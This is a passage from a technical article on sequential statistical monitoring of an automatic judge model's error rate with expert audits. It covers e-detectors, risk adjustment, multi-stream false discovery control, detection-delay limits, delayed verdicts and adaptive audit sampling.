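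The method depends on the expected rates. The Parsonnet score leaves out lung disease and the technical difficulty of a patient's coronary arteries. Both matter, but surgeons would have to judge them subjectively, and a surgeon who rated every patient as difficult would always appear to do better than predicted. For the same reason, a team should take a task's difficulty from facts such as its length or category, not from the judge model's rating. Otherwise an update that makes the judge rate more tasks as difficult would raise the expected error rate and hide the judge's errors. Steiner and colleagues also want an independent clinician to review the deaths behind each alarm, since an unrecorded risk factor might explain them.

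Researchers are still working on charts that surgeons will use. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) starts from the difficulty of making a chart that is statistically rigorous and that surgeons without statistical training can read.

### One monitor or many

Risk adjustment removes the effect of the task mix, but the chart still combines all the tasks, so a fault in one small type can be hidden by good results on the others. A separate monitor for each type would find the fault, but there would be more chances for a false alarm and fewer audits per monitor.

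Suppose the team has 20 equally common types and wants a 5% lifetime false-alarm probability for all of them together. The usual solution, the Bonferroni correction, gives each monitor a twentieth of that probability, so its bettor must reach 400 dollars instead of 20. For a rise to 8% against a limit of 5%, this doubles the delay from about 370 audits of that type to 740. Thin sampling lengthens the delay even more, because each type gets only ten of the week's 200 audits. Without the correction, the 370 audits would take 37 weeks instead of two. With it, detection takes 74 weeks.

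E-detectors don't need to divide the false-alarm budget among types that share one stream of audits. Before each audit, a new bettor arrives with one dollar at the monitor for that task's type. While every type is within its limit, the expected total across all the monitors is at most the number of audits so far, as with one monitor. With an alarm line of 208,000 dollars, the chance of any false alarm in a year of 10,400 audits is at most 5%, whether there are two types or fifty. The only remaining drawback is that each type gets only some of the audits.

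The table compares three monitors that use that alarm line. The overall monitor tests the 5% limit. The risk-adjusted monitor allows the odds of an error to rise a quarter above those expected for each task type. The separate monitors allow similar rises, to 2.5% for easy tasks and 15% for hard ones. Delays are measured in weeks of 200 audits each and are calculated using only the bettor who arrives at the change point, with the best stake for that change.

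| Change | Overall rate afterwards | Overall monitor | Risk-adjusted monitor | Separate monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard share grows to 60%, judge unchanged | 8% | 8 | No alarm expected | No alarm expected |
| Errors double on all types | 8% | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| Errors double on hard tasks only | 6.4% | 32 | 26 | 11 |
| Errors rise from 2% to 20% on refund requests | 4.9% | No alarm expected | No alarm expected | 5 |

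The separate monitors are the only ones that respond to the fault in refund requests, and they find it in about 48 audits of that type because the error rate rises so much. They are slower than the others when the whole judge gets worse, since each uses only part of the evidence. They can also find only faults that match the team's categories. Without a monitor for refund requests, the fault would be diluted among the other easy tasks.

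Li tested this with a monitor of product quality, using scores from a strong judge as the truth. The main monitor kept a separate betting process for each of the 30 combinations of five scoring criteria and six topics, while a simpler version pooled the topics. In simulated streams of 1,200 items, the quality of one topic fell on one criterion after item 300. When the fall was mild, the pooled monitor never detected it in 60 runs, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. The main monitor caught almost none of the mild falls at 10%, half at 20% and nearly three quarters at 30%. When the fall was severe and the strong judge scored 20% of the items, the pooled monitor caught 32% of the falls and the main monitor caught 88%.

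Li's monitors ignore falls of up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the six topics were equally common, a fall in one of them would have to exceed 0.3 to move the pooled average by more than that, so more data would not have helped the pooled monitor. Li also chose a kind of fall that the cheap judge scoring every item could not detect. The result shows how pooling dilutes a fall in one topic, but the detection rates depend on the kind of fall chosen.

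A team running many monitors also needs to know how far to trust the list of types they flag. Statisticians often limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged items that are false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) shows that monitors with a finite ARL can't guarantee such a limit. They will eventually raise an alarm even if no stream has changed, and if the team acts on that first alarm, every type on the list is wrongly flagged. The worst-case false discovery rate is therefore 100%, however long the ARL is.

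They propose limiting the error in proportion to the expected monitoring time. If this "error over patience" is at most α, the false discovery rate is at most αB for any stopping rule that lasts B observations on average. Their procedure keeps an e-detector for each stream and ranks them by size. With K streams, it flags the top r if each of their e-detectors has reached K/(αr). Their main simulation had 100 streams, a horizon of 400 steps and a 5% budget. To be flagged alone, a stream needed an e-detector value of 800,000, while ten streams flagged together needed 80,000 each. Because the threshold falls when several streams have strong signals, the procedure suits a judge update that harms many types at once.

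When no stream changed, separate charts without a correction for the number of streams raised at least one false alarm in 97% of runs, compared with 3% for the new procedure. When ten streams changed, the new procedure took an average of 85 observations per stream to flag eight of them, compared with 61 for the uncorrected charts and 104 for a Bonferroni version. A rival method holds the false discovery rate at 5% at every fixed time, but when no stream changed and the user acted on its first alarm, 91% of runs ended in a false report.

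These streams were mostly bell-shaped measurements with a shift of half a standard deviation, which is much easier to detect than a rise in a rare error. Another of their simulations, closer to audits, used streams of counts, some of them usually zero, and multiplied the expected count by 1.75 after the change. A hundred steps later, many changes in the low-count streams were still undetected because those streams produced too few extra events. A rise in errors is hard to detect for the same reason on types where the judge rarely errs.

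Dandapanthula and Ramdas also compared their approach with monitors that combine all the streams and detect only whether something has changed. The combined monitors usually raised an alarm sooner, especially when many streams changed, but they do not identify which streams changed. A team can run both kinds. If it adds an overall e-detector to the separate ones, two bettors arrive before each audit instead of one, so the alarm line has to double to 416,000 dollars to keep the same yearly limit. For a rise to 8% on all the work, that delays the overall monitor's alarm by about 86 audits, or less than half a week.

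## What limits the speed of detection?

Every delay described so far depends on how many audits the team can make, and expert time limits that number. The team might make up for having few audits by choosing them better, for example by auditing more when something looks wrong or by concentrating on tasks where the judge tends to fail. Researchers disagree about how much this can help.

### The evidence limit

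With each audit, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new error rate and the tolerated one, so

delay in audits ≈ ln(threshold) / KL divergence

With a threshold of 10,000, the e-detector takes 1,140 audits to detect a rise to 8%. If the team audits 2% of its 10,000 tasks a week, the judge grades 57,000 tasks before the e-detector detects the rise. The table gives the same calculation for three sizes of rise.

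| Error rate after the rise | KL divergence per audit | Audits | Weeks | Tasks graded meanwhile | Wrong verdicts beyond the tolerated 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.0010 | 9,280 | 46 | 464,000 | 4,640 |
| 8% | 0.0081 | 1,140 | 5.7 | 57,000 | 1,710 |
| 12% | 0.0377 | 240 | 1.2 | 12,000 | 850 |

Smaller rises in the error rate cause more total harm before the alarm than larger ones, because the harm per task grows in proportion to the excess over 5%, while the evidence per audit grows roughly with the square of that excess. Lowering the alarm threshold would help little, since the delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold.

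Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves a counterpart of Lorden's limit for this setting. As the threshold grows, no monitor can have a delay much below ln(threshold) / KL tasks, even if the team audits every task. The result covers any monitor whose chance of a false alarm within the first t tasks is at most t divided by the threshold, which is the guarantee that e-detectors give. The proof compares the faulty judge with an imaginary one, built by giving errors less weight and correct verdicts more until the error rate is exactly 5%. The imaginary judge is within its limit, so the monitor can raise an alarm on it only rarely. Each task separates the two judges by at most 0.0081 on average, whatever information the monitor has about the task, and for very large thresholds the monitor needs a total separation close to the threshold's logarithm.

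The limit ignores smaller terms that still matter at a threshold of 10,000, so adding up all the bettors' wealth could reduce the delay to about 450 audits. With the team's numbers, the finite version of Cao's inequality rules out only delays below about 165 tasks. The table is therefore better for comparing rises in the error rate than for predicting the best possible monitor's delay.

Detection takes 1,140 tasks when every task is audited and 57,000 when 2% are audited. A better choice of which tasks to audit could reduce the 57,000 to no fewer than 1,140.

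### Late verdicts

If experts take a week to return their verdicts, every delay in the table grows by a week. That is minor for a rise to 6% but nearly doubles the delay for a rise to 12%. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, where a manager uses an automatic judge and selected human audits to find the best of several service systems. They prove that late audits lengthen the time to a decision by at most the longest audit delay and leave the monetary cost unchanged.

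The more serious risk is bias, because errors may take longer to confirm than correct verdicts. Suppose a judge's error rate has risen from a 4% baseline to 8%, so a week's 200 audits include 16 errors, and half of those errors are still waiting for a second opinion at the end of the week. The team then has 8 errors among 192 returned audits, or 4.2%, which is close to the baseline. The bias can also go the other way. If the judge is still at 4% but makes obvious errors that experts confirm quickly, the first 100 audits returned may include all 8 of the week's errors, for a measured rate of 8%.

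The team can avoid this by processing audits in the order it requested them, regardless of when they arrive. A few late verdicts need not hold up the rest, because the monitor can count each missing one as correct until it arrives. This can only lower the evidence for a rise, so it cannot cause a false alarm. If the audit then finds an error, the monitor replaces the factor 0.968 with 1.6. The stake on each audit must depend only on verdicts from earlier requests.

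Ten late audits lower the logarithm of the evidence by 0.32, about as much as 40 audits of a judge with an 8% error rate raise it. A whole missing week would lower it by 6.4, so the team should leave a batch out of the calculation until most of its audits have come back.

*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes the same problem in experiments. Most anytime-valid methods assume a fixed order of observations, which fails if a treatment changes which people have reported an outcome by a given date. An update to the judge could have a similar effect by making its errors subtler and slower to confirm.

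### Waiting for the next audit

A monitor can use the gap between 1,140 and 57,000 tasks by auditing rarely while all seems well and heavily once it doesn't. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) describes a CUSUM that does this. While the sum is at or above zero, the monitor uses every observation. When the sum falls below zero, the monitor skips a number of observations that depends on how far the sum fell, then resumes.

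For any fixed share of observations used before the change, this monitor's delay provably approaches ln(ARL) / KL as the required ARL grows. That is Lorden's limit for monitors that use every observation, so skipping observations appears not to lengthen the delay. The proof assumes continuous likelihood ratios, which data made up of zeros and ones do not have.

Cao shows what the limit hides. A rule that sees only its own past audits learns nothing between one audit and the next. If the team audits every 50th task and the judge changes just after an audit, 49 tasks pass before the monitor can notice anything. Cao proves that the worst-case delay, counted in tasks, is at least about

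ln(threshold) / KL + 1 / b

where b is the share of tasks audited before the change. Hou and colleagues hold that share fixed while the evidence time grows, so the wait of 1/b becomes negligible. In Cao's analysis the share shrinks as the threshold grows, and the wait remains a fixed part of the delay. Cao, the sole author, discloses that large language models helped to develop the proofs, so the result deserves an independent check.

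This bound needs more than a limit on the ARL. A monitor could choose at random, before the first task, either to audit every task with a threshold of 500,000 (probability 2%) or to audit nothing and raise an alarm at the first task (probability 98%). Its ARL is at least 10,000, and it audits 2% of tasks on average. But if it is still running after the first task, it is auditing every task, so it never has to wait for an audit. As in the early-alarm lottery, it meets the ARL limit despite a 98% chance of an immediate false alarm.

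For the team, 1/b is 50 tasks, or 4% of the evidence time. The two would be equal if the team audited one task in 1,140, about nine a week. Actual detection rules take much longer than this minimum. In Cao's simulation, the error rate rose from 7% to 14% against a limit of 10%. The fastest of 12 rules that used only past audits took 4,692 tasks to detect the rise at the largest budget and 20,601 at the smallest. Compared with auditing every task, the extra delay was 33 to 39 times 1/b.

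When the monitor resumes auditing, the first verdict it checks is usually correct, so it pauses again. Suppose the team uses Cao's version, with a score that rises by 0.223 for an error and falls by 0.010 for a correct verdict. The monitor audits every task until the score drops below zero, then pauses. At the baseline error rate of 4%, it audits about nine tasks on average before pausing, so it must then skip about 450 tasks to keep its audit rate at 2%.

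When the error rate rises to 8%, the first audit after each sleep is still correct 92% of the time. By a rough calculation, only one sleep in 17 leads to continuous auditing, so the monitor sleeps through about 7,600 tasks before continuous auditing begins. Collecting the evidence then takes about 1,140 more, for a total of about 8,700 tasks, or less than a week's work.

That compares well with the 57,000 tasks needed at a steady 2% audit rate, but only if experts can check every incoming task once the monitor stays on. They would have to complete about 1,140 audits in less than a day. Cao's budget limits audits only before the change. If experts can never do more than 200 audits a week, collecting the evidence still takes more than five weeks.

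*Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) describes a monitor that uses an accurate, expensive test while its running sum of evidence for a change is at or above zero, and a cheap test while the sum is below zero. Its detection delay stays within a constant of the delay from always using the expensive test. A team could use expert audits as the expensive test and a second automatic judge as the cheap one. But the method requires the team to know how both tests behave before and after the change, and the change must affect the cheap test's results.

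### Letting the incoming tasks trigger audits

The tasks themselves can also end the wait, because the team sees all of them without paying for an audit. Cao's trigger works in blocks:

1. Measure the average features of ordinary tasks, such as their length or type, during the initial period.
2. After each block of new tasks, compute how far its averages are from the ordinary ones.
3. If the distance exceeds a limit, audit every task in the next block. Set the limit so that ordinary tasks exceed it only in a share b of blocks.
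4. Bet on the audit results as usual. A task without an audit multiplies the evidence by 1.

The shift in the tasks determines only when the experts audit the judge. It never counts as evidence that the judge's error rate is too high, because tasks can change a great deal without the judge making more errors than the team tolerates. Cao proves that when a harmful change also shifts the tasks, this trigger removes the wait and saves at least 1/b tasks.

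Cao's study of US census data shows why a shift should not count as evidence of harm. A model trained on Californian records to predict income had an error rate of 17.1% on other Californian data, and the limit on the error rate was 20.1%. The average features of people in Washington, DC, and in South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. A monitor that treated a shift of that size as harm would have raised a false alarm in DC.

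Cao then simulated monitoring with these records and with a second task, predicting travel times, using 500 runs per condition. The trigger took about 840 to 2,230 tasks to detect harmful shifts, and this delay hardly changed as the budget fell from 1% to 0.2%. The best of three rules that used only past audits took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long. Cao picked this rule after seeing the results, which favours the rules without a trigger.

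The trigger fails when the judge gets worse but the tasks stay the same. Cao simulated this by flipping outcomes without changing the inputs. At the smallest budget on the travel task, the trigger failed to detect the change within 200,000 tasks in all 500 runs, while the rule based on past audits failed in two runs. A hybrid of the trigger and the rule failed in 49 runs because each part had only half the budget.

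A silent update to a judge is this kind of change, since customers send the same work as before. The team can instead watch for a changed fingerprint or an alarm on the anchor set, neither of which requires new audits. Either signal can trigger extra audits in the same way, but it doesn't count as evidence about live work.

The other drawback is the amount of labelling. After the harmless shift in DC, the trigger requested more than 99.7% of all labels because it kept comparing the new population with California. The team would have to do nearly 10,000 audits a week instead of 200. Cao tried a version that resets its reference once labels show that the shift is harmless. This reduced the labelling in DC, but Cao tested it only on the income task.

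Resetting would be slow for the team because its margin is narrow. Showing with 95% confidence that a judge at 4% is below 5% takes about 2,660 audits (3.0 / 0.0011), even with the best stake. A cap on extra audits is a simple protection and does not affect the false-alarm guarantee.

### Auditing some tasks more than others

The team can also audit long tasks at a higher rate than short ones. Suppose it splits its 200 weekly audits evenly between the two, although short tasks make up 80% of the work. The judge errs on 2% of short tasks and 12% of long ones, as before.

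| Task type | Tasks a week | Audits | Expected errors found | Tasks each audit stands for | Estimated errors in all the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8,000 | 100 | 2 | 80 | 160 |
| Long | 2,000 | 100 | 12 | 20 | 240 |

The experts find 14 errors in 200 audits, or 7%, which appears to breach the 5% limit. The inverse-probability correction weights each audit by one divided by its chance of selection, which gives weights of 80 or 20 here. The corrected estimate is 400 errors in 10,000 tasks, or 4%, which matches the true rate.

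Ao and colleagues prove that when a team audits the cases where an automatic judge seems unsure, a simple average of the results can stay biased no matter how many cases the team audits.

Very small audit probabilities can make the estimated error rate jump. If the team audits one type of item at a rate of one in 1,000 and finds one error, that error counts as 1,000 and raises the week's estimate by ten percentage points. A minimum audit rate, like the one in Gao and colleagues' procedure, prevents such jumps.

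The audit probability must also come from a rule that the team fixed using past data. The rule may depend on the current task's type, and the team may change it every week based on earlier audits. But the random draw must not depend on whether the verdict is wrong. Otherwise the expected multiplier of a bet can exceed 1 even for a healthy judge, and the false-alarm guarantee fails. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, start from a bet whose stake depends only on past data and derive a method that needs fewer labels.

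Well-meaning people can break this condition. Suppose the support staff take five wrong verdicts that customers complained about and add them to a normal week's 200 audits. The measured error rate rises from 4% to 13/205, or 6.3%. Weighting can't correct this, because nobody knows the chance that a customer would complain. The team should use the complaints to repair the judge and keep them out of the monitor. An expert who opens a task and skips it because it looks tedious causes the same problem.

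The best unequal audit rates reduce variance by only the 15% calculated earlier. At those rates, the team would audit about 127 short tasks and 73 long ones a week.

### Raising the audit rate as evidence grows

The monitor can adjust how often it checks items based on the evidence it has accumulated, rather than on the tasks. Li tested such a rule on the product-quality monitor, where a strong judge checks a sample of the items that a cheap model scores. The chance of a check starts at a set minimum and rises towards 100% as the bettor's wealth approaches the alarm line. This chance depends only on past wealth, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

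The table shows the results for a mild fall in quality on one topic, with 60 runs per rule. The delays are medians over the runs that detected the fall.

| Rule | Items checked while quality is normal | Falls missed | Delay in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 10% | 10% | 98% | 789 |
| Steady 20% | 20% | 50% | about 660 |
| Steady 30% | 30% | 28% | about 585 |
| Rising from a floor of 10% | 11% | 53% | 706 |
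| Every item | 100% | 2% | 327 |

Li describes the rising rule as only tying with the steady 20% rate. The rising rule missed two more falls in 60 runs, which is well within chance, and was slightly slower, but it needed about half as many checks while nothing was wrong. It missed 22% of severe falls, against 12% for the steady 20% rate. With a floor of 2%, it missed 95% of the mild falls, because the rate cannot rise until a few checks have produced some evidence.

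The formula explains part of the tie. Li's rule raises the rate in proportion to the bettor's wealth, but evidence grows on a logarithmic scale. With the alarm line at 300 dollars, a bettor with 17 dollars is halfway there on that scale, yet the rate has risen only from 10% to about 15%. Most of the increase therefore comes late in the wait.

Two rules that relied on the cheap model's scores did worse. One checked items whose score was close to the quality bar. It caught every mild fall but cost 88% as much as checking everything, because many healthy items score close to the bar. The other predicted how much evidence a check would provide. The cheap model rated healthy work too generously, so the prediction was always zero and the checking rate stayed at its minimum.

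Li explains the tie with a theorem from Sfyraki and Wang (2026), *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, but describes it too broadly, as proof that sampling the most uncertain items is no better in the long run than a fixed budget. The theorem covers only rules that set the audit rate before seeing the current task. For these rules, Sfyraki and Wang show that a standard learning method for choosing the rate ends up at the highest rate the budget allows. More audits always reduce the variance, so a rule that cannot tell tasks apart should spread its full budget evenly. They also repeat an earlier result that, among rules that do look at the task, the best one audits uncertain tasks more often.

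The evidence against uncertainty-based sampling comes from their experiments. On a post-election survey, a rule that ignored uncertainty produced slightly narrower intervals than one that gave it half the weight, and results on three other datasets were similar. One possible reason is that the uncertainty estimates were poor. These results concern the average of an unchanging stream, so they do not rule out a gain from auditing more after a change.

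Other experiments found clear gains from targeting checks when a problem was confined to one part of the work. Yi and Yang (2025), in *Change detection with adaptive sampling for binary responses*, simulated two production lines with pass-or-fail results, one of which had become worse. Their method sends more checks to the line with the more suspicious results. With 20 or more checks in total, it was more likely to detect the change than an equal split. Ao and colleagues studied choosing between systems, rather than detecting a change in one. In their synthetic tests, concentrating audits where the judge was least reliable cut the total cost of finding the best system by 48–50% compared with uniform auditing.

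When the judge's error rate on refund requests jumps from 2% to 20%, a monitor for those requests alone needs about 48 audits to detect the change, which takes five weeks at ten audits a week. If the team moved half of its 200 weekly audits to refund requests as soon as it became suspicious, those audits would take half a week.
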